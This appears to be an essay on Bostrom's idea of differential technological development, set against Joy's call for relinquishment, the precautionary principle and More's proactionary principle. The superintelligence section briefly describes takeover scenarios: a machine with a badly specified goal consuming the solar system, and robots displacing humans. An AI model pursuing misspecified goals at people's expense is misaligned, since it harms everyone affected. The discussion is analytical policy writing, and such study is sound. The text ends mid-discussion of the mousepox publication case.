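# Differential technological development as a third path between precaution and proaction

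## The argument over dangerous technologies around 2000

Differential technological development is a policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival.

Other answers to the same problem already existed or soon would. The *precautionary principle* is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is scientific proof of it. *Relinquishment* goes further and means deliberately giving up a line of research or a technology because of its dangers. The philosopher Max More wrote the *proactionary principle* as a rival to precaution. It leaves people free to innovate unless those who want restrictions can justify them. Bostrom and the people around him argued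 largely from forecasts, because most of the technologies that worried them did not yet exist.

### What makes a risk existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope, the size of the group in danger, and intensity, how badly each member would be harmed. People can recover from an endurable harm or learn to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their lives. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories, which Bostrom illustrates with examples.

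| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The last box holds existential risks, which could wipe out all the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, even though it would destroy the cities it hit.

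The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and named three other kinds of disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a sliver of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper", such a civilization slowly loses whatever made it valuable. A permanent halt in technological progress counts as a crunch, so anyone who accepts the definition cannot treat it as the safe choice.

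Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he meant the best estimate available at the time of the decision. Some physicists on the atomic bomb project worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure beforehand. The computer scientist Bill Joy told the same story in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), adding that the test went ahead after a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million. Estimates of the danger from all sources together were far higher. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent for extinction. Bostrom called his own number a subjective opinion, and all such figures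 are best read that way.

People have mostly learned to manage dangers by living through them. Earthquakes, epidemics, car accidents and the Chernobyl reactor fire all left survivors who could work out what had gone wrong and change their habits. An existential disaster leaves nobody to do that, or nobody able to repair the damage, so people have to pay in advance for protection against something that has never happened. Bostrom added that existing institutions, and probably human fear itself, developed in response to smaller hazards. Markets will not provide enough protection either, because everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they paid for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others. There are partial exceptions, such as small meteors, which help astronomers estimate the odds of a large one, but most of the serious risks on Bostrom's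 list have no milder version to study.

### The technologies people feared

*Molecular nanotechnology* meant building machines atom by atom. The physicist Richard Feynman had raised the possibility in a 1959 speech, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed it into a vision of the future in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The central device was the assembler, which would use a design, chemicals and energy to build a wide range of solid objects with atomic precision. Drexler and two co-authors later imagined assemblers making very cheap solar power, curing cancer and producing almost anything for about the price of wood.

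The fear was about machines that could copy themselves. Joy quoted Drexler's own warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Specialists called this the gray goo problem. Bostrom worried less about an accident of this kind, since engineers could avoid self-copying, seal the machines in, or make them depend on a chemical not found in nature. But these precautions would not stop someone who wanted to cause the destruction, so he put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a rough ranking of possible causes of sudden extinction, and accidental misuse sixth.

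He also expected attack to be easier than defence, because a destructive self-copying machine seemed simpler to design than a worldwide artificial immune system that could stop it. Bostrom called the time between the arrival of the first and the deployment of the second a *period of vulnerability*. Inspectors would have little to look for during this period, because the work would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. These concerns depended on assemblers being built. Joy thought the breakthrough quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020.

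People worried about engineered disease could already point to an experiment. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had produced a form of mousepox with 100 percent mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. They quickly published their work in the open literature. The virus does not affect people, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Bostrom most feared a virus with a long latency and a high death rate, since it could spread far before anyone fell ill. Joy called the danger a "White Plague", after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, takes revenge with a disease he has made.

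Not everyone in the debate foresaw the mousepox result, which *New Scientist* reported in January 2001. Replying to Joy the previous May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence.

Superintelligence was the most speculative of the three. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the subject, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The history traces the main argument to the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the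 same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for such runaway change and listed human extinction among its possible results.

People who worried about such machines feared different dangers. Joy, following the roboticist Hans Moravec, pictured robots that reproduce and displace humans as a superior species displaces an inferior one. Bostrom pictured a programming mistake in which someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A machine with a badly specified goal and enough power could do this without being hostile. Bostrom thought an ordinary war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

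Nobody had much evidence about when intelligent machines would arrive. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) announced a May 2000 discussion on "run-away AI", whose organizer asked participants to assume human-level machines within 5 to 30 years. Max More remarked that artificial intelligence seemed to move further away with every step forward.

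Joy grouped these technologies together because each involves things that copy themselves, such as a virus or a self-copying machine, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected small groups, and even individuals, to be able to use them with little more than knowledge, while only states had managed to build nuclear weapons.

### A small circle and the order of events

Most of the people in this debate knew one another, largely through two Californian organizations. Drexler started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, who was married to Drexler and wrote a book with him, organized its nanotechnology conferences, according to a profile by the Bootstrap Institute. Joy told the audience at the first conference, in October 1989, that scientists could not do their science and ignore the ethical issues.

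The Extropy Institute grew out of a magazine that More and others founded in 1988. Its members were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The programmes in the institute's *Conferences & Summits* show how far the two memberships overlapped. Drexler gave the keynote in August 1997, and the same programme included a talk called "How to be Cautious and Conservative". In 1999, More, Bostrom and Peterson sat on a panel at Berkeley to report on their organizations.

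Members of the Foresight circle had been discussing the dangers for years before the wider public heard of them. In February 1999 Drexler, Peterson and ten others met in Monterey to draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology. They were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In a news report of 13 March, Markoff (2000) presented Joy as an insider departing from his industry's habitual optimism. Joy used the term "relinquishment" for what he proposed, and replies soon followed.

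More's reply is dated 7 May. He complained that Joy had ignored years of work on the subject and had never contacted the Extropy Institute. The complaint was perhaps fair about the essay's sources, but Joy was not new to the subject. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and less than two weeks after More's reply he attended Foresight's spring gathering in Palo Alto. The photographs in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) include him, Drexler and Peterson. One working session there discussed whether to embrace technological advances or relinquish some of them. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 had first alarmed Joy, and Kurzweil (2000) answered him in *Promise and Peril* in October 2000.

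Bostrom took his ideas to the same community a year later, presenting an early version of the paper to a special-interest group at Foresight's spring gathering on 20–22 April 2001. Its title included the words "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). On 12 May, he offered a draft to readers of the Extropians' email list in a message titled *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2001). The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished paper in 2002.

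In the acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks Joy for discussions, along with Pat Parker, who had attended the Monterey workshop. He also acknowledges comments from the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas; the economist Robin Hanson, who spoke at both institutes' meetings; and John Leslie, whose extinction estimate Joy had used. The references include works by Drexler, Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge, as well as the Foresight guidelines and Joy's essay.

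Much of the agreement in these writings, for instance on the feasibility of assemblers, came from people who had been reading and listening to each other for a decade, so it counts for less than the same agreement among strangers would. The precautionary principle developed elsewhere, in German policy and international environmental agreements. In a footnote, Bostrom accepted as its core wisdom that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, but warned that stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, easily become simplistic.

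More's principle came last and arose from a different dispute. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held a two-week online summit to oppose *Beyond Therapy*, a report on human enhancement by President Bush's bioethics council. The speakers also criticized the precautionary principle, which they saw opponents of biotechnology rallying around. More drew on their statements for the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* that year, and the speakers he credits include Freitas, Kurzweil and Peterson. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) is dated 29 July. In November More was still asking for comments on an "almost-final" text in a message to the Extropians' list, also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005).

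Bostrom therefore made his proposal about three years before the proactionary principle existed, so he cannot have meant it as a compromise between that principle and the precautionary one. The proposal can be called a "third path" only in hindsight. Bostrom was instead responding to calls for relinquishment. His section on differential technological development does not mention Joy, but it opens with the claim that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, which is the obvious objection to Joy's plan.

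More was already part of the argument in May 2000, when he urged faster development with a special effort on protective measures in his Extropy Institute reply. That is close to half of what Bostrom proposed a year later. The other half, which More's reply lacked, was about delay.

Bostrom and More meant different things by "proactive". Bostrom wrote that existential risks call for a "proactive approach", by which he meant foresight and a willingness to pay for preventive action. For More, being proactive also meant "learning by acting", which Bostrom had ruled out for existential risks.

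## The case for precaution and for giving research up

Much of the support for the precautionary principle comes from cases in which governments acted too late. For example, regulators took little notice of the danger of asbestos while there was no proof that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof arrived, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

### What a precautionary principle contains

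Most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*: a threatened harm, the state of knowledge about it, and the action called for. The philosopher Daniel Steel combines them into a template, in which people should take a certain precaution if a threat meets a certain harm condition and they know a certain amount about it. How strict the principle is depends almost entirely on how someone fills in these three elements. A version that bans anything that could conceivably cause injury would stop most human activity, while one that requires only monitoring, and only when there is good evidence of irreversible damage, would burden almost no one.

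The two most quoted wordings fill them in differently. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998.

| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
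| Knowledge | Lack of full certainty is no reason for postponing measures | Measures are due even without full proof of cause and effect |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective, and states act according to their capabilities | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Procedure | No mention | Open and democratic, with a look at all alternatives, including no action |

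Under the Rio wording, governments can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they can still cite other reasons, such as expense. The Wingspread statement creates a duty to act, sets no minimum level of harm, and shifts the burden of proof. Max More's proactionary principle would reverse that shift.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that shift means the proposer has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Critics often take it to mean that an inventor must prove a product absolutely safe, which nobody can do, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. It also gives a practical argument for the shift, taken from Alessandra Arcuri. A company whose product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise has a reason not to look for problems, whereas a company that must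 make a case for safety has to investigate. However, the height of the threshold matters more than who has to reach it, and Wingspread doesn't set one.

Steel also compared historical cases where regulators acted too late with cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. Many of the second group involved no regulation at all. Most of the others involved limited rules that did little damage and were fairly easy to undo, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel concludes that regulation tends toward delay because influential people profit now from activities whose harms are uncertain or far away.

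This is decent evidence about chemicals and pollution, but weaker evidence about new technologies in general. Inventions that never appeared leave little for historians to find, so a survey of excessive precaution will probably miss some of the worst examples. For threats to human survival, there is no comparable record on either side.

### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy wanted something stronger than either wording. His argument starts from technologies that can copy themselves and from what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", the power of small groups to do enormous damage without large facilities. Governments could hope to notice a weapons programme that needed rare materials or large-scale activities, but with these technologies, more people would be able to do the damage as more people understood the subject.

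Joy noted that government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in small steps that each looked sensible. These companies worked for profit, and he saw no money in publicizing the dangers. He also argued that control after a discovery comes too late, because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and can be copied freely. He thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-copying could come suddenly, without the large and difficult last step that preceded the first atomic explosion.

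People would therefore have to act beforehand, and Joy considered three options. Some people suggested that humanity spread into space, but Joy replied that most people would be left behind and that the danger would probably follow the rest. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that it could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy thought that defences against engineered organisms and robots would have similar problems, would not be ready in time, and would be at least as dangerous to develop as the thing they were meant to stop. The remaining option was relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

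Joy's argument depends heavily on rejecting shields, and he rejected them by analogy, mainly to autoimmune disease and to the Reagan administration's missile defence plan. He gave no reason to think that *every* defence would be as dangerous as the attack, and a better vaccine or a faster way to detect an outbreak is not obviously that dangerous. But if Joy was right, his objection applies well beyond Drexler's shield, and speeding up protective technologies would not solve the problem either.

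To show that people can give up a dangerous technology, Joy pointed to biological weapons. The United States abandoned its programme unilaterally and without preconditions. It reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be doing the hard part for its enemies and for terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Joy contrasted this with the atomic bomb. Work at Los Alamos began because of Germany but continued after Germany's defeat. An American plan of 1946 to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency failed, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that an arms race is very hard to stop once it has begun.

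The weapons treaties would be an imperfect precedent even if every signatory had kept to them, because they banned weapons but left biological research alone. A country that renounces anthrax bombs still has its vaccines and drug industry, whereas Joy was asking people to leave certain things undiscovered in fields with huge civilian markets. He acknowledged that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from permitted work, and that the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial. He expected to need inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, some of them in cyberspace. His plan also called for new protection for trade secrets, an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists willing to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He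 did not list the research to be given up, so it is difficult to say how much his plan would cost or whether inspectors could enforce it.

### The call for a moratorium on nanotechnology

In January 2003, the ETC Group, a Canadian-based organization that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, made a more limited demand. Its report *The Big Down* called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials so that governments could assess their effects on health, the environment and society. The group also worried about self-copying machines, but the moratorium concerned very small manufactured particles, which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen without much research on what they did inside the body. The possible harm from these particles was much smaller than the harm Joy feared, and evidence for it was much easier to collect.

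Governments declined to impose a moratorium. In December 2003 the United States passed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. In their 2004 report, the two academies found no case for a moratorium, but they recommended that laboratories and factories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. They also recommended that nobody release free particles into the environment, for instance to clean up polluted land, until researchers knew more. These recommendations were themselves precautionary and fit the Rio wording quite well. The academies accepted that uncertainty could justify action, but disagreed with the campaigners about which action to take.

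### Choosing by the worst case

A philosopher who defends precaution has to explain why a disaster of unknown probability should outweigh benefits that look fairly secure. Decision theorists distinguish *risk*, where people can put probabilities on outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under uncertainty, people can't calculate which option is best on average. One rule they can still use is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

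As a rule for everything, maximin is absurd. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. It applies only when:

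- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second, because an extra $50 matters very little compared with being shot.

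The second condition has caused the most argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it makes the principle trivial, since anyone would accept a nearly free escape from catastrophe, and that real precautions, such as those against climate change, are expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replied that the dollar cost does not settle the matter. Suppose the world could rule out catastrophic climate change, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by getting its luxury goods two years later. This would cost an enormous sum, but people could still reasonably say that they cared little about it. Gardiner concluded that the dispute is about what people can reasonably do without, which is an ethical question.

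That argument supports precaution on climate change better than it supports Joy's case for relinquishment. Joy admitted that the new technologies might cure most diseases and significantly lengthen life, and someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a cure. The closing pages of his essay, which can seem like a digression, help his case here. He argued that material needs have a limit, that near-immortality is not the only utopia worth wanting, and, following Thoreau, that people are rich in proportion to what they can do without. Readers who accept this can get from maximin to relinquishment. For other readers, maximin supports relinquishment only where the loss is small, as with a ban on self-copying machines that can survive in the wild, if safer machines could do the same useful work.

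The fourth condition excludes fanciful threats. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other writers have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and that a threat must reach some minimum level of plausibility before it justifies any precaution. On David Resnik's account, one of several in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, even when people think it almost impossible. Assemblers were a borderline case in 2000, because arguments from physics supported them but no one had built a working one.

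Bostrom and Leslie both estimated the probability of disaster. Anyone who trusts their estimates faces a risk rather than an uncertainty, so the first condition of Gardiner's principle is not met and the principle no longer applies. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) avoids this problem by grounding the precautionary principle in risk-avoidance, meaning extra concern for bad outcomes, rather than in a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, rough estimates do not remove the case for caution. In any case, Bostrom preferred a rule about the probability of disaster to maximin.

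*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports special precautions against catastrophe for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes the probabilities are unknown. The first two reasons are about correcting predictable mistakes, so they hold even for someone who thinks maximin is a bad rule.

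A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), treats irreversible harm separately. It argues that when regulators do not know how large or how likely such a harm is, they should secure an "option" by giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. This favours a pause over a permanent ban, because a pause prevents the harm in the meantime and a government can lift it when it learns more.

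### Does precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the principle in its strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected it because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulation also creates risks. A ban on genetically modified crops may protect an ecosystem but also take cheap food away from people who need it. If any possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both the crops and the ban. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, added that the principle gives people guidance only if they ignore some of the risks they face.

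The case for relinquishment is awkward for anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because under that definition a permanent halt to technology, the most thorough form of relinquishment, is one of the disasters that precaution is supposed to prevent.

Defenders first reply that few people hold the version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks. Most wordings cover only serious harms, although the Wingspread statement partly supports his reading because it refers to "threats of harm" without requiring that the harm be serious. The economist Alan Randall adds that the principle leads to paralysis only if the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal, and that in the historical cases they usually were not.

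Steel's answer is more systematic. He requires any version of the principle to be *proportional*. *Consistency* means that the version must not rule out the precaution it recommends, and *efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this test. To build a consistent version, one picks a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as the harm, and then requires as little evidence as possible without making the rule contradict itself.

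Joy's case shows how this might work. A rule against anything that could conceivably cause human extinction would exclude both research on self-copying machines and a ban on that research, since one can conceive of an asteroid that only such machines could deflect. Suppose instead that the rule excludes a ban only if there is a credible way for the disaster to happen while the ban is in force. A twenty-year ban on one type of machine may well pass, because the chance of a fatal impact in that time is tiny. A permanent ban on whole fields of science probably fails, since over a long enough period some natural disaster that technology could have prevented becomes likely. If accidents are the only worry, efficiency might then favor a less burdensome measure over even the short ban, such as the design precautions Bostrom mentioned.

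So the paradox does not defeat precaution, but the versions that survive it are narrower than what Joy proposed, and people can still disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson assigned a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

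| | Treatment works | Lake recovers by itself | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, *minimax regret*, favours the choice whose result could fall least far below what the best choice would have given. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse, if the iron would have worked, while adding the iron could turn out at most 5 worse, so this rule favours adding it. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. The same disagreement will come up for any protective technology that has side effects.

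The weak versions face the opposite complaint. Sunstein thinks the Rio wording avoids the paradox only by being trivial, because everyone already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for doing nothing. Steel disagrees, and history supports him, because opponents of regulation have often cited a lack of proof as a reason for doing nothing. He adds that the weak version rules out relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis where nobody can supply the probabilities it needs. Others doubt that there is a single principle to defend. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argued that it sounds plausible only because it is vague. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, points to various precautionary practices in navigation that cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

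### How regulators read the principle now

Official readings of precaution have moved away from prohibition. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* advises regulators to focus more on the conditions of a technology's use than on whether to approve it. It quotes the researcher Andy Stirling's summary, "Precaution is about steering innovation, not blocking it". Its example is an imaginary regulator with modern scientific knowledge who must decide whether to approve the first steam engines. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, but a refusal would also have prevented the escape from general scarcity that industry made possible, and nobody in the early 1800s could have predicted either result. The OECD would have the regulator run small pilots, monitor the effects, and change the rules as evidence comes in.

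Part of the pressure for this came from industry. In 2013 the European Risk Forum asked the European Union to adopt an "innovation principle", under which officials would assess how every new rule affects innovation. The OECD notes that this principle has no legal standing comparable to that of precaution. It also reports a European Environment Agency warning that products now change so fast that, by the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the maker has modified the product and can again claim it is safe. The agency therefore wants regulators to act on weaker evidence than scientists would normally require.

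Pilots and gradual expansion suit steam engines, whose failures do limited damage and teach people something, but they suit Joy's self-copying machines badly because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. For dangers like that, the more relevant recent work is Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses artificial intelligence among other examples. Its section ‘We simply do not know’ takes its title from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used the phrase for matters whose probability nobody can calculate. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10 percent or 60.

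Sunstein now gives maximin a qualified defence. He says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by ruling it out. They can often answer roughly even when they don't know the probabilities. Ruling out every worst case from AI, for example, would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A society that faced twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and spent whatever it took to remove the first, might have nothing left for the other nineteen, or for lesser disasters that were 90 percent likely. He adds that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers had offered as good cases for maximin, now look badly out of date. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would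 be imprudent. He accepts that people who follow this advice will sometimes take too many precautions.

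## The case for freedom to innovate

Too much precaution also does harm, but its victims are harder to identify. Journalists can find the patients a drug killed, but nobody can name the people who died because a drug arrived ten years late. Max More thought that defenders of precaution didn't count these deaths. His alternative, *The Proactionary Principle*, is a procedure for deciding when to restrict a technology. It presumes that people should be free to innovate unless a regulator makes a good enough case for a restriction.

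### What the principle requires

In the version of July 2005, More announces nine component principles and then lists ten.

| What it settles | Component | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it |
| Method | Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate |
| | Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute |
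| | Simplicity | Use no method more complex than necessary |
| Costs of restriction | Comprehensiveness | Count lost opportunities, and the costs and risks of substitutes |
| | Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological and natural risks by the same standard |
| Which risks come first | Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones |
| | Prioritization | Rank threats by whom they affect, how soon, how certainly and how lastingly |
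| When to restrict | Proportionality | Restrict only if the possible harm is both probable and severe enough |
| | Renewal | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision later |

The burden of proof matters most early in the life of a technology, when little is known and neither its maker nor a regulator can usually prove whether it is safe, so whoever carries the burden loses. The Wingspread statement puts the burden on the maker, while More's principle puts it on the regulator. More does not say how strong the regulator's case has to be, except that the probability and severity of the harm must be "significant". His principle is also open to Arcuri's objection that a company without the burden has little reason to look for dangers.

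The rules about the consequences of restricting technology are the most persuasive part. They require anyone comparing options to include doing nothing and to consider what people will use in place of a forbidden technology. More's example is the Environmental Working Group, which opposed pesticides because traces of them might cause cancer. He complained that the group had apparently ignored the chance that restricting pesticides would itself raise cancer rates. Defenders of precaution can accept these rules quite easily, because Steel's consistency test already excludes precautions that cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

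In ranking threats, More puts risks to human life before risks to other species and, within reasonable limits, non-lethal threats to human health before threats to the environment alone. He also puts immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent effects before temporary ones. He does not explain what to do when these rankings conflict, as they do for a disaster that is distant and uncertain but irreversible.

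If a harmful activity also has benefits, regulators should discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. Restrictions should be proportionate to the probable effects. Max More expected most technologies to have some bad effects, and he preferred to compensate people and repair the damage.

More kept revising the list. The 2004 draft of *The Proactionary Principle* had seven factors and included no instruction for decision makers to reconsider a restriction later. The November 2005 text had ten components, but they differed from those in the other ten-component version. More had folded triage into prioritization and added a rule about respecting tradeoffs, under which people with different values should make their own choices about risk whenever feasible. This rule suits an experimental treatment, which a patient can accept or refuse, much better than a risk that one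 laboratory imposes on everybody. The preference for proven threats over hypothetical ones appears in all three versions.

### More's six objections to precaution

Four of More's objections to the precautionary principle concern dangers that its users overlook:

- They imagine the worst case for a new technology but assume that doing without it will have no disastrous consequences.
- They spend money and attention on speculative threats while infection and hunger are killing people now.
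- They treat restrictions as harmless, although slower economic growth lowers living standards, and poorer countries are less healthy.
- They favour nature over humanity. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones, while public fear is mostly about synthetic ones.

More's other two objections are about fairness. He thought precaution shifts the burden of proof illegitimately, partly through its name, which makes campaigners look responsible and inventors look reckless. He also thought it conflicts with the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. In his view, precaution works like a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before the trial, but no court is involved, and nobody has to pay for harm caused by stopping the activity.

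Liability does give companies a reason to look for dangers, which partly answers Arcuri. But this incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A firm worth $1 billion would lose no more in court over a $1 trillion disaster than over a $1 billion one, and a large enough disaster would leave no courts to hold the firm liable.

More argued that if people had widely applied the precautionary principle in the past, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays, and no travel beyond walking distance. This is plausible for one wording he gives, which forbids any new technology until science proves it harmless, but much less plausible for the milder Rio wording. He knew the difference between strong and weak versions but called all of them inadequate. His more recent cases are less dramatic. Alar, a chemical that regulates apple growth, left the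 market in 1989 after what he considered a misinformed public outcry. That was three years before the Rio Declaration, and the withdrawal looks more like a result of ordinary public alarm than of a legal principle.

The inventions on More's list also fail in limited ways. A faulty X-ray machine injures patients one at a time, and doctors can change how they use it. His examples are good evidence for trial and error with technologies that fail this way, but weak evidence about a technology that might fail everywhere at once.

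### Fuller and Lipińska's political version

In *The proactionary imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the legal scholar Veronika Lipińska turned More's idea into a political philosophy. They present the choice between precaution and proaction as the defining ideological divide of the twenty-first century, and expect a division between "up" and "down" to replace the one between left and right. Technocrats and free-marketeers would go up, toward enhanced bodies, digital minds and space, while communitarians and traditionalists would resist.

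Most people who share More's outlook trust markets to spread the benefits of technology, but Fuller and Lipińska do not. They want an equal "right to enhance" and propose "hedgenomics", in which people who share a genetic condition pool their resources. Fuller presented the same idea to the centre-left in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), which traces the welfare state's image problem to John Rawls, the philosopher whose conditions Gardiner had used to defend precaution. Fuller and Lipińska, both Unitarian Christians, also think people should embrace "playing God", and one chapter of their book calls for recovering the science of eugenics.

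In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith welcome the book's attention to fairness but doubt much of the rest. They object that Fuller and Lipińska would let everyone steer research even though people have very unequal information about it. The reviewers also point out that the "up" outlook is not new, since politicians have long offered economic growth in place of redistribution, and that the line between liberating and oppressive eugenics remains contested.

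An equal right to take risks fills a gap in More's principle, which barely addresses who gets the benefits. This right works for volunteers but gives no guidance about an experiment that might kill people who never agreed to it.

### The mousepox virus

The mousepox accident of 2001, in which Australian researchers made an unexpectedly deadly virus, is one such case. More's principle would almost certainly have allowed the experiment. Mice were a known nuisance, the danger was hypothetical at best, and an objector would have had no evidence to show a regulator. Most versions of the precautionary principle would have allowed it too, because nobody had a specific threat in mind.

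The harder decision was whether to publish the result. Under More's rules, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to keep it secret. Triage also favours publication, since ordinary diseases are known to kill people and an altered smallpox virus was only a possibility. A regulator also has to consider what other scientists might do with the information, such as design better vaccines.

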